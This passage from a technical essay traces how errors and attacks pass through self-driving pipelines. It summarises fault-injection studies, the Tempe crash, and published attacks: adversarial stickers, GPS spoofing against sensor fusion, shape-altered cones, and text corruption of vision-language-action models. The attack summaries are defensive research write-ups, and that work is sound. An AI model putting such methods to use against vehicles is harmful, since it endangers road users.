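If the planner does request braking, the controller smooths the request, so one that lasts a single cycle may slow the car only slightly. The actuators apply whatever force the controller commands. No later component can correct an error, so the only slack left is the distance to the car behind.

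A missed object follows a different course, and its effect on the planner depends on how long the detector misses it. If the detector misses the cyclist in one image, the tracker can estimate the cyclist's position from the last known speed, and the planner still receives a nearly correct list of objects. If the detector misses the cyclist for several seconds, the tracker will eventually delete the track, and the planner's list will no longer include the cyclist.

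### Error permeability

In 2001, Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, proposed a measure of how readily a component lets errors through. For input *i* and output *k* of a component, the error permeability is

P(i, k) = Pr(error in output k | error in input i)

A value of 0 means that no error on that input reaches that output, and a value of 1 means that every error does. The value depends on the type of error and on what the component is doing at the time, but not on how often errors arrive, so engineers can estimate it without knowing how often the sensor fails. A value of 0 doesn't prove that an error was harmless, because the error may have left a wrong value inside the component that hasn't yet affected the output.

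The weight of a path through several components is the product of their permeabilities. Suppose that a corrupted camera image produces a wrong object list with probability 0.6, a wrong list produces a wrong track with probability 0.5, a wrong track produces a wrong plan with probability 0.9, and a wrong plan produces a wrong brake command with probability 0.8. The weight of the path is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216

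The chain masks more than three quarters of the errors, even though no single stage masks more than half. Halving the share of errors that any one of the four stages passes on halves the share that reaches the actuator.

The probability of a wrong brake command is the path's weight multiplied by the probability that the image is corrupted. If one image in a thousand is corrupted, that probability is about 0.0002 per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, which gives nearly eight wrong brake commands an hour. Most would last a tenth of a second and have no noticeable effect.

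Now suppose that the same image also feeds a program that finds lane markings, and that an error can reach the brakes by this second route with a weight of 0.10. If the two paths are independent, the probability that the error gets through by at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.216) × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.29

Adding the weights would give 0.316, which double-counts the cases in which both paths carry the error. A second route is a safety feature when it brings independent information, but here it brings the same bad image to the brakes.

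Hiller and colleagues measured real values in the software of a system that stops aircraft on short runways and aircraft carriers. A cable catches the aircraft, and the software sets the brake pressure on the drums from which the cable unwinds. They ran the software on a desktop computer with a simulated aircraft, flipped one bit of an input signal at a time and compared each run with an error-free run. They flipped each of the signal's 16 bits at ten different moments for each of 25 combinations of aircraft weight and speed, which gave 4,000 injected errors per signal.

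Errors in the counter that registers the drum's rotation reached the pulse count with a probability of 0.480. From there they reached the pressure target with a probability of 0.477, the regulator's output with 0.884 and the valve with 0.860. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.174 for the whole path. The regulator would have passed on 92% of errors in the pressure reading, but the module before it masked every error that the researchers injected into the pressure sensor's signal. A component that passes on most errors can therefore do little harm if the component before it masks them.

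These figures count any difference from the clean run as an error. They measure how often the valve command changed, not how often an aircraft would have run off the end of the runway.

### When the multiplication goes wrong

The path weights are only as reliable as the assumption that the links are independent, which may be false for several ordinary reasons.

Paths often share links. In the aircraft system, an error in the pulse count can reach the pressure target directly or through a variable that records which checkpoint the aircraft has passed. The two complete paths have weights of 0.174 and 0.132. The formula for independent paths gives a total of 0.28, which is too high in this case because both paths begin with the same link and end with the same two. Counting each shared link once gives 0.24.

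Multiplying permeabilities can also hide danger, because a second check adds little if it looks for the same errors as the first. Suppose that half of a detector's errors are implausible, such as a car that jumps sideways by 10 metres, and half are plausible. A tracker that rejects only the implausible ones has a permeability of 0.5. If the planner, tested separately on the same mixture, rejects the same errors, its permeability is also 0.5, and the product is 0.25. In the assembled car, however, the tracker has already removed every error that the planner could catch, so the planner passes on all the rest and the combined permeability is 0.5.

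External conditions can make several stages worse at once. Fog, for example, increases the detector's errors and shortens the distance at which the planner first receives data about an obstacle. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) allows for this kind of dependence in a mathematical model of a car that must perceive a hazard and then respond to it. The model assumes that the response is at least as likely to fail after a perception failure as after a correct and timely detection. Even so, the overall accident risk depended mainly on how often the response failed when perception had worked, because perception failures were rare in the model. This result would probably not hold in fog, which makes perception failures more common.

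Hiller and colleagues also follow a feedback loop only once, because each further pass has a lower or equal weight. This is reasonable for ranking paths, but it leaves out errors that build up over repeated passes.

### Fault injection in whole driving systems

Fault injection means putting faults into a system on purpose and recording what happens. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) did this with two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's and Baidu's, in simulated traffic. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within a metre of an obstacle in front or left its lane.

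The researchers first injected random faults, flipping bits in the NVIDIA system's graphics processor calculations 2,400 times. About 1.9% of these faults changed a steering, throttle or brake command without any warning, but the car stayed safe every time. Another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze, which a backup system can detect. Earlier studies had tested driving systems' neural networks in isolation and found wrong outputs in up to 20% of cases, so many errors in a single component evidently never reach the actuators.

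Jha and colleagues give three reasons why an error may not cause a collision. The system recalculates everything many times a second, so a brief error often has no time to reach the actuators. Filters in the tracking and control stages smooth out sudden changes. And at most moments, nothing is close enough to hit.

The researchers then used these reasons to look for the exceptions. They built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each component's output influences the others, to estimate how a given fault would change the car's safety margin. This margin is the obstacle-free distance minus the stopping distance. From 98,400 possible faults, they used the network to select 561 that should turn a positive margin negative. When they injected these into the Baidu system, 460 of them (82%) produced a hazard, whereas about 5,000 random injections had produced none.

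The effect of a fault can depend heavily on when it occurs. In one example, a car is accelerating on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second when another driver changes into its lane, cutting its safety margin from 20 metres to 2. At that moment a fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car uses up the remaining 2 metres, and full braking then comes too late. A few seconds earlier, the same fault would probably have caused at most a slight surge.

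The 82% measures how well the model chose its faults, not how often faults cause accidents. The hazardous faults belonged to only 68 of the 7,200 scenes, each a single camera image. Many of these scenes came just as the system first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. Because the dangerous moments make up less than 1% of the drive, the random tests can't show that hazards are absent.

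Lasting faults were harder to mask than brief ones. In one run, the researchers held the throttle at its maximum for 30 images in a row. The car braked to compensate when the fault came early enough, but a late fault left too little distance to stop. NVIDIA's system performed better than Baidu's when the researchers deleted obstacles, partly because it had a separate network for finding clear road, which could keep the car out of an occupied space even if the object was missing from the object list.

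#### Errors inserted after perception

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) inserted errors, which they call hallucinations, between perception and control, regardless of what might cause such errors. In their simulation, a car has to cross a one-way street between five other vehicles that have the right of way. They ran it 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with the injection program switched on.

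The odds of a collision were about 1 in 100 without injected errors and roughly three times as high with them. Omitting a vehicle from the list multiplied the odds by 5.2, creating a blind area by 4.9, and adding a nonexistent vehicle by 2.2. Delaying the information by 0.29 seconds had no measurable effect on the odds, but delaying it by 0.58 seconds tripled them.

The direction of an error mattered as well as its size. When the researchers rotated the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right, the odds rose sevenfold, while the same rotation to the left made no significant difference. Deleting or inventing the first vehicle in the queue multiplied the odds by six. Doing the same with the third vehicle cut them to about a quarter of normal. An error can evidently make a car safer by accident. The reason here was probably the third vehicle's position.

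For what Nascimento and colleagues call permanent errors, the program decided once, at the start of each run, whether to insert an error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Most of those runs therefore contained no error, so the odds ratios probably understate the effect of an error when it occurs.

The closest distance between the vehicles fell by about 1.6 metres even at the 1% setting, almost as much as at 50%. Errors that rare can't easily explain the drop, so the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. The collision figures look more reliable, since at the 1% and 5% settings they didn't differ significantly from normal. The controller was deliberately simple, and a commercial one might mask more errors.

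#### Tests on real computers

Simulations usually run on ordinary desktop machines and miss faults that depend on a car's own computer. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a rig that runs the driving software on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry, with simulated roads and traffic. The paper is mainly about using a language model to write test scenarios, but it also reports results from earlier tests on the rig. In one series, the rig discarded a share of the camera images. The table gives the percentage of drives that the car completed successfully.

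| Manoeuvre | Design | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | Separate stages | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Tight bend | Separate stages | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | Separate stages | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |
| Keeping in lane | One network | 100 | 100 | 94.2 | 90.3 |
| Tight bend | One network | 98.4 | 98.4 | 92.6 | 84.6 |

The cameras supply ten images a second, so losing 10% means losing about one a second. A car following another vehicle at a steady distance can nearly always manage without that image, but a car that is overtaking fails almost half the time. The permeability of the whole chain therefore depends on the manoeuvre, and a single average for the car would hide this.

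In a second series, the researchers flipped bits in the perception, planning and control programs. Faults in perception did the least damage and faults in control did the most, with planning in between. Jha and colleagues found something similar in 2019, when the throttle command was the most frequent target among the faults their model chose. An error in perception may be filtered out during tracking, prediction or planning, but no later stage follows the control program.

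This ranking is per fault, so control doesn't necessarily cause the most accidents. Control programs are relatively simple and seldom wrong, while perception errors are very common. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, sorted the 2023 crashes of self-driving cars in California by what went wrong. In half of them, another driver rear-ended a self-driving car that had braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that didn't exist. Missed detections accounted for 10% and planning mistakes for 7%. The remaining third involved unexpected actions by other people.

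Cummings points out that human drivers are struck from behind in only about 30% of their crashes, which makes the 50% suspicious. But a cautious car that brakes for good reasons will also be hit from behind more often, so the "possibly" is warranted. The figures do suggest that falsely detected obstacles matter more on real roads than the simulated intersection implies, since nobody was driving behind the car in the simulation.

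Errors can also start in the car's high-level instructions rather than at a sensor. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests in which these instructions are faulty, such as an order to skip a checkpoint or drive through a restricted area. Perception and control can both work perfectly while the car carries out such an order.

### Components that learn from one another

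The errors described so far had identifiable causes, such as a streak of sunlight or a flipped bit. Machine learning adds a less familiar kind of dependence, in which correcting one component can create an error in another.

A learned model mixes all its inputs together, so if one input starts to behave differently, the best way to use the others changes too. Sculley and colleagues (2015) call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. The same applies when one model's output is another model's input, because the second model learns to work with the first as it is, including its mistakes.

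Suppose a detector reports every distance 10% too short. A planner learns from recorded drives in which good drivers began to brake 50 metres before an obstacle. The detector recorded those 50 metres as 45, so the planner learns to brake at a reported distance of 45 metres. If engineers then correct the detector, the planner still brakes at a reported 45 metres, but that is now the true distance. The car is more dangerous because it begins to brake 5 metres later than before, even though the detector is more accurate.

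*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi et al., 2017) demonstrated the effect in a program that writes captions for photographs. One component recognised objects in the picture, a second turned them into candidate sentences and a third chose the best sentence. The researchers had people correct one component's output, ran the rest of the program on the corrected version and had people judge the captions. Some corrections made the captions worse, probably because the later components had adapted to the usual mistakes of the earlier ones. The experiment doesn't show how often the same thing happens in cars.

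Software updates create a problem for using permeability in practice. If engineers measure the permeability of every component and then retrain the detector, its new mistakes may differ in kind from the old ones. The planner's measured value may then no longer apply, even though the planner hasn't changed. Manufacturers update their software often, and each time they would need to retest the whole chain, not just the part that changed.

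### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, is probably the best public record of an error passing through a driving system, because investigators could examine what the software had recorded at each stage.

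The sensors worked, and the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). With the half-second delay and braking strength assumed in the earlier motorway example, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, so there were more than three seconds to spare.

The system first classified the woman as a vehicle, then switched several times between "unknown object" and "vehicle" before settling for a while on "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's designers hadn't provided for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

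The wrong labels alone needn't have been fatal, since a car should avoid a bicycle as carefully as a pedestrian. The damage came from the next stage, which stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions to predict her path whenever her label changed. Instead, the system generally assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. She was walking steadily across the road, and a few of her successive positions would have shown this whatever the label.

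The tracking stage masked most of the detector's error in the cyclist example, but here it enlarged the error, turning uncertainty about what the object was into a wrong prediction of its path.

The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 23 metres left. Braking could still have reduced the speed of the impact. But Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator to take over. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian, and was still travelling at about 39 miles per hour.

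The pause was designed to mask errors, and it would have suppressed the kind of false obstacle that Cummings suspects played a part in half of the Californian crashes. It also suppressed a real obstacle, because a stage that waits for confirmation can't distinguish real obstacles from false ones until the confirmation arrives.

Two further protections were missing. Uber's engineers had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off whenever their system was driving, and the operator was looking at a mobile phone. The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the technical sequence matters too, because a more attentive operator might have saved Herzberg's life without fixing the defects in the software.

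An autonomous car also lost track of a person in a later crash, in San Francisco in 2023. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by the company Cruise. According to Cummings, the Cruise car detected her and braked hard but still hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. The car then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Its motion sensors had registered a collision immediately after the camera detected a pedestrian, but no component combined the two pieces of information.

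Cummings attributes this to computer vision having no memory. That seems too general, since trackers provide a form of memory. The Uber system in Tempe had a tracker, but its designers had programmed it to discard that memory under certain conditions.

### One network from camera to steering

An end-to-end model is a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands, with no hand-overs in between. This design removes several of the errors described above.

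A detector normally leaves out any object whose confidence score falls below a set limit. If the limit is 0.5, it drops an object that scores 0.45, and the planner receives no sign that something might be there. An end-to-end model can keep the weak evidence and slow the car a little. It also doesn't have to choose between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown". In principle, it could learn that drivers brake for anything that moves across the road towards them, which would have been enough in Tempe. Because all the model's parts are trained together, no part stays adapted to mistakes that another has stopped making.

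However, the dependence between parts moves inside the network, where errors still pass from layer to layer. Retraining the network to improve its behaviour at roundabouts may change its behaviour on motorways. Sculley's principle arguably applies more strongly here, since engineers can no longer be sure they have left any part unchanged.

A pure end-to-end model also lacks some useful intermediate outputs that investigators and engineers could inspect. The Tempe investigators could follow the changing labels because the system produced them. With an end-to-end model, they would have had the camera images and the steering and brake commands, and would have had to infer the rest. Engineers could measure the model's overall permeability, the probability that a bad image leads to a bad command, but couldn't divide it among stages. Nascimento and colleagues say that their method also suits end-to-end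 systems, but it works by altering a list of objects, so it's hard to see how it could apply to a network that never produces one.

Developers can compromise by training the whole network together and having it also output a list of objects or a map of free space. These outputs help with testing, but even when they are correct, the network may not have used them to steer.

The test results in the table include only one manoeuvre that both designs attempted, the tight bend. The single network is PilotNet, which NVIDIA developed to keep a car in its lane using images from a front camera. On the bend, with a tenth of the images missing, the system with separate stages succeeded in 88.8% of drives and PilotNet in 84.6%. PilotNet was already slightly behind when only 1% of the images were missing, so most of the difference may be unrelated to how errors spread.

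The other differences also make it hard to draw a conclusion. PilotNet can't overtake, so it wasn't tested on the manoeuvre in which lost images did the most harm to the other system. Yuan and Kurdahi report the bit-flip tests only for the system with separate stages. They chose PilotNet as a simple example of an end-to-end model, and it is much simpler than the ones car companies are now developing. We don't yet know whether those newer models mask errors better or worse than a chain of separate stages. Finding out would require testing both designs on the same manoeuvres with the same cameras and faults.

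## When an attack on one component changes what the whole system does

Most chance errors disappear before they affect the brakes, but an attacker can choose the error. Since about 2017, researchers have found many ways to cause errors in a car's detector. Typically they print a pattern on a sticker, put it on a stop sign (part of the outside world in Herpig's attack surface) and count the camera images in which the detector misses the sign. That count measures the effect on one component, but people at the junction care about the system-level effect, which is whether the car drives through without stopping.

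An attack's effect on one component can differ completely from its effect on the whole car. In tests since 2019, the effect on the car has depended mostly on when the component failed, how long the failure lasted, and whether the car could check the component's output against an independent source.

### A fooled detector in a car that stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how the same altered stop signs affected both the detector and the whole driving system. They tested three published attacks on four widely used detectors, printing the signs at full size and filming them along the path a car would drive, from 45 metres away to 4. From the films, they calculated a detection rate for each stretch of the approach. They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign and deleted detections at random to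 match those rates. After the detector, the simulated car used an ordinary tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program.

The car stopped at the line in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, even though the attacks had fooled the detectors in about 45% of images on average and the most successful had fooled them in 71%.

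The difference comes from the tracker, which keeps an object on its list through short gaps in detection. The tracker had always added the sign to its list before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time, which at 30 miles per hour is about 15 metres from the line. In the five metres before that point, one of the detectors still found its altered sign in 90% of images.

The 71% also overstates the attack's effect, because much of it consists of misses that the sticker didn't cause. It averages results over nine stretches of road, and in the five beyond 20 metres, that detector never found an unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 15 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one (76% against 71%).

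### The distances that matter

A missed stop sign matters only between the distance at which the detector would normally pick it up and the distance at which the car must start braking. Farther away, the detector would not detect the sign anyway, and closer in, the car can no longer stop in time. Earlier attacks gave equal weight to all apparent sizes of the sign. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to focus on the critical distances and repeated the tests. The table gives the results for three YOLO detectors before and after the redesign.

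| Detector | Images missed, all distances | Images missed, critical distances | Runs in which the car passed the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 25 mph: 0% → 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 25 mph: 0% → 40%; 30 mph: 0% → 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 25 mph: 0% → 10%; 30 mph: 0% → 80%; 35 mph: 0% → 100% |

The overall rate of missed images rose by only about 17 to 21 percentage points, while violations went from none to about 70% of runs. Someone who looked only at the detector would have seen a moderate improvement in the attack. Each violation rate comes from ten runs, so the true rate behind any single 0% could be as high as about one in four, but the overall increase in violations is far too large to be chance.

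At 25 miles per hour, the car can wait until it is quite close to the sign before it brakes. Between 10 and 15 metres, the redesigned sticker fooled YOLO v5 in 4% of images, the lowest figure in the table. The tracker picked up the sign at that range, and the car always stopped. Even after a further adjustment, the attack succeeded in one run out of ten.

Braking strength also changed the outcome. At 35 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop, and the original attack on YOLO v5 never succeeded against it. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 36 metres, and the same sticker made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. The detector was the same, but the car now had to detect the sign from farther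 away, where the sticker worked much better.

The finding that older attacks have no system-level effect is limited to stop signs and firm braking. When Wang and colleagues tested an earlier attack that hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs without the redesign and 82% with it. Speed mattered here too. With YOLO v5, the original shirt caused no collisions at 25 miles per hour but caused collisions in 60% of runs at 35.

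### How long the tracker keeps an object

Trackers generally use two counts to filter out a detector's mistakes. A tracker adds an object to its list only after the detector has found it in several images in a row, and removes an object only after the detector has missed it in many. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended values of 6 and 60 for a camera that takes 30 images a second. At those values, an attacker who wants to erase a car from the list must fool the detector for two seconds without a break.

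That is harder than it sounds. If an attack fools each image independently with a probability of 0.98, the probability of 60 successes in a row is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

and at 0.70, roughly the best rate that anyone had then achieved on a road, it is practically zero. But the protection depends heavily on the settings. Apollo's tracker, as Wang's team configured it in 2023, deletes an object after only six misses. An attack that fools 70% of images has a 12% chance of fooling any particular six in a row, and it gets many chances as the car approaches.

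Jia and colleagues also got around the tracker's tolerance for missed detections by shifting a vehicle's detected position slightly to one side instead of making the vehicle disappear. The tracker matches the new position to the same vehicle and estimates that it is moving sideways, as happened with the cyclist in the low sun. When the attack stops, the tracker's estimate is too far from the real vehicle for the next correct detection to match.

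In tests on 20 clips of recorded traffic, the attack needed two or three altered images on average. Altering three in a row succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for erasing the vehicle. The tracker's filtering, which had masked the effect of erasing the vehicle, amplified the effect of this attack.

With the recommended settings, a phantom vehicle can stay on the list for two seconds after the attack ends, while the real one stays off it for a fifth of a second, the time it takes to collect six new detections. The phantom seems the more serious problem, because a parked car that appears to swerve into the lane could cause two seconds of hard braking in front of other traffic. If the car ahead drops off the list for a fifth of a second while both cars are travelling at the same speed, the gap hardly changes, so a crash would probably require the car ahead to be braking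 at that moment. The experiment couldn't settle this because it used altered recordings, with no planner or vehicle to respond.

#### Signs in production cars

Some cars on sale keep road signs in memory for much longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four production cars from leading American-market brands. They tried to hide stop signs and 25-mph speed limit signs in 30 combinations of sign, attack and car. Only two combinations worked, though they worked every time, giving an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar recognition models.

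One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, however long that takes. To hide a sign, an attack must succeed at every moment at which the car might detect it. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once. If there are *n* such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

hiding a sign: pⁿ
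inventing a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999, so memory masks almost all missed signs and makes false ones almost certain to register. When Wang and colleagues recalculated older results with memory included, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the detector's inner workings.

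Memory may not explain all 28 failures. The attackers designed their stickers using publicly available detectors, and a sticker that fools one network often doesn't fool another. The tests measured whether the sign appeared on the car's display, so they don't show what an automated car would do with a false or missing sign.

### When a second source disagrees

A tracker compares a sensor's current readings with its recent ones, and an attack that lasts long enough can corrupt both. Checking against a different sensor should offer better protection, provided the attack doesn't reach it. Two studies of multi-sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, show how this protection can fail.

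#### A false position that takes over

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied how Apollo works out where the car is. It combines satellite positioning (GPS), a lidar program that matches the surroundings to a detailed map, and motion sensors. An attacker can transmit false GPS signals, and such attacks are fairly common. The researchers cite an investigation that counted 9,883 incidents affecting ships' systems in Russia from 2016 onwards. In Apollo, however, the lidar contradicts the false position five times a second, while GPS delivers only one reading a second.

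Apollo merges the readings with a Kalman filter, a standard method that gives each measurement a weight according to its uncertainty. In one dimension, the weight of a new GPS reading is

weight = u / (u + g)

where *u* is the variance of the current estimate and *g* that of the reading. Apollo also applies an outlier test. A common version rejects a reading *z* that lies too far from the current estimate *x*, namely when

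(z − x)² / (u + g) > 3.84

Suppose, for example, that the GPS has a typical error of 20 centimetres and the current estimate has a typical error of 10 centimetres, so that g = 0.04 and u = 0.01. The largest false jump that passes the test is about 44 centimetres, and with a weight of 0.2 it moves the estimate by 9 centimetres. If the estimate's typical error rises to 40 centimetres, a jump of 88 centimetres passes and, with a weight of 0.8, moves the estimate by 70 centimetres. Greater uncertainty in the estimate lets larger false jumps pass and gives them more weight, so the same attacker can move the estimate about eight times as far.

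The real system behaved much like this. With artificial, noise-free sensor data, even the most damaging ten-second sequence of false GPS signals moved Apollo's position estimate by less than 8 centimetres. On a recording from a real drive in California, no attack in 76% of ten-second periods could produce the error of about 90 centimetres needed to take a car off a local road. In 14% of them, the error could exceed two metres. The lidar readings had become less certain in those periods, so Apollo gave GPS more weight. The estimate then drifted until the outlier test, which should have excluded the false GPS readings, rejected the correct lidar readings instead. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over.

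An attacker can't produce these uncertain periods at will, but can follow the car and wait for one. On six recorded drives, an attacker who could continue the attack for two minutes pushed the estimate far enough for the car to leave the road in at least 97% of attempts, and far enough for it to enter the oncoming lane in at least 91%. On the Californian recording, false signals of random size achieved these results in only 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts, respectively. The 97% and 91% figures use the settings that worked best on each recording, which an attacker would know only afterwards. With settings worked out in advance, the rates were about 84% and 81%.

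The other components then carry the error through the system, even though they are working correctly. If the position estimate is a metre too far to the right, the controller, which is meant to keep the car in the middle of the lane, steers it to a metre left of the middle. Obstacle detection won't necessarily prevent this, because in such designs only the positioning system determines whether the car is in its lane. A camera that measured the distance to the lane markings could reveal the error without relying on the filter.

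#### An object that neither sensor detects

Fusing a camera with a lidar relies on at least one of them being right. A sticker misleads a camera by changing an object's colours, but it hardly affects a lidar. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered an object's shape, which affects both sensors. Their main example was a traffic cone that looked slightly worn or damaged.

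In a simulator, a car running Apollo drove towards a traffic cone at 30 kilometres an hour on a single-lane road. It hit an altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. The camera and lidar programs both missed the altered cone in every frame. No tracker could fill this gap, whatever its settings, because it never received a detection of the cone to track.

The cone attack is a common-cause failure followed by a cascade. The GPS attack, by contrast, reaches only one sensor and succeeds when the other sensors' readings are temporarily too uncertain to correct it. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar to defend against the cone but warn that the cone's altered shape might affect radar as well.

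The physical evidence is weaker than the evidence from simulation. On a real road, a lidar on a car detected a specially shaped 75-centimetre cube in only 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box, but that test had no camera. The researchers tested both sensors together on a small model road, where neither detected the altered cone in 18 of 20 positions. At full scale, those positions would be only 3 to 3.5 metres from the car. The researchers calculate that a car at 25 miles per hour must detect an obstacle at least 7 metres away, so the model-road test covers only distances at which detection would already be too late.

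The attack also assumes full knowledge of the car's detectors, though an object designed for one combination of detectors fooled others about 75% of the time. Many cars have separate emergency braking. Cao and colleagues reply that it is unreliable, citing a study in which popular models failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time. Even at that rate, emergency braking could mask the error 40% of the time, and their simulation didn't include it.

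### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces actions. The newest ones for driving first write brief reasoning, such as a note that the car should slow down for the vehicle ahead, and then output a path. Like other end-to-end models, they have no separate tracker or planner that could mask an error.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of NVIDIA's models, Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. They left the camera images unchanged and corrupted the text input with stray capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, without changing its meaning. The tests excluded malicious instructions, which are a bigger concern when language-model agents communicate with each other. A poor speech-recognition system could produce similar corruption without any attacker.

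The researchers first replayed recorded scenes and tried many corruptions on each, an open-loop test in which the model's output doesn't affect what comes next. For Alpamayo 1, at least one corruption changed a given part of the reasoning in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on the part. They then ran 50 scenes in a closed-loop simulator and applied one random corruption at every step, without searching for an effective one. This altered the meaning of the reasoning in up to 62% of runs and the car's path in up to 72%.

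A run counted as a successful attack if, over some continuous stretch, the car strayed from the reference path by more than a set amount beyond its deviation in an uncorrupted run. The car didn't have to crash. Because the simulator is partly random, two uncorrupted runs can also differ, so some of the 72% may be ordinary variation. But collisions and departures from the road or lane also became more frequent, and these matter regardless of the path threshold the researchers chose.

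These attacks share two of the features that helped earlier ones succeed. The text stayed corrupted throughout the run, so no clean text arrived later to correct it. The network also had no separate stage that compared the text with the cameras' accurate, independent view of the road. A simple filter that cleaned the text before it reached the model removed much of the problem.

Perhaps the most important result is that the model's written reasoning and its driving changed largely independently. Sometimes the reasoning changed with no effect on the car's path, and sometimes the car strayed badly while the reasoning hardly changed. Engineers therefore can't rely on the written reasoning to detect an attack. Further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, made Alpamayo 1.5 more robust in ordinary conditions but could worsen the consequences of a successful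 attack.

### Simulators, tracks and roads

Researchers increasingly accept that testing a component alone isn't enough. *AD²* (2026) compares end-to-end driving systems in a closed loop, with and without attacks, on the grounds that open-loop tests are insufficient. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 stop-sign result as a reason to run such tests on physical hardware too.

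A simulator is good for finding out why an attack succeeds or fails, because researchers can change one setting and repeat the same drive. The evidence about braking distances and tracker settings is therefore fairly convincing. Simulators are less reliable for predicting how often an attack would succeed on a road. In the stop-sign tests, for example, the simulator deleted detections independently of one another. Real misses tend to come in runs because consecutive images are similar, and a tracker drops an object after a long run of misses. The original stickers may therefore be somewhat more dangerous than their 0% result suggests.

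On a closed track, researchers can use real sensors, brakes and computers and can repeat an attack without endangering anyone. Such a test could show that an altered cone makes a particular car crash. But the scene would be staged, often with little other traffic, so the test couldn't show how other drivers would respond or how often an attacker would find suitable conditions. Cao and colleagues didn't test a complete self-driving car, even on a track, because of cost and safety. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a partial solution, a platform that connects simulated traffic to real hardware or a real vehicle.

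Public roads provide the most realistic conditions, but a road test doesn't necessarily measure an effect on the whole system. In an earlier experiment that Jia's team cites, researchers drove past altered signs on real roads at a steady 30 kilometres an hour and fooled the detector about 70% of the time. That is good evidence about the detector in real light and at real distances. Unlike the simulated stop-sign tests, though, the experiment didn't measure whether a car would have stopped.

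## Feedback and timing faults

In a closed loop, an error that reaches the actuators also affects what the sensors measure next. The next measurement may reveal the error and let the car correct it, or the wrong action may put the car in a situation it handles badly, leading to further errors. The outcome depends partly on how long information takes to travel around the loop.

### Errors that compound

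Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Suppose a program learns to steer from a driver who stayed near the middle of the lane. It makes a small mistake and the car drifts towards the edge. The recordings contain hardly any examples of a car at the edge, so the program is more likely to make a second mistake, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

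Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Learning theory usually assumes that a program will meet the same kind of data in use as in training, but a program that acts influences its own later inputs. Let *e* be the program's error rate in situations the expert would have encountered, *T* the number of steps, and 1 the most that any step can cost. If errors don't compound, the extra cost compared with the expert is at most about eT. If they do, the bound grows as eT². For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, this gives

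without compounding: 0.001 × 100 = 0.1
with compounding: 0.001 × 100² = 10

The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the program then gets every remaining step wrong.

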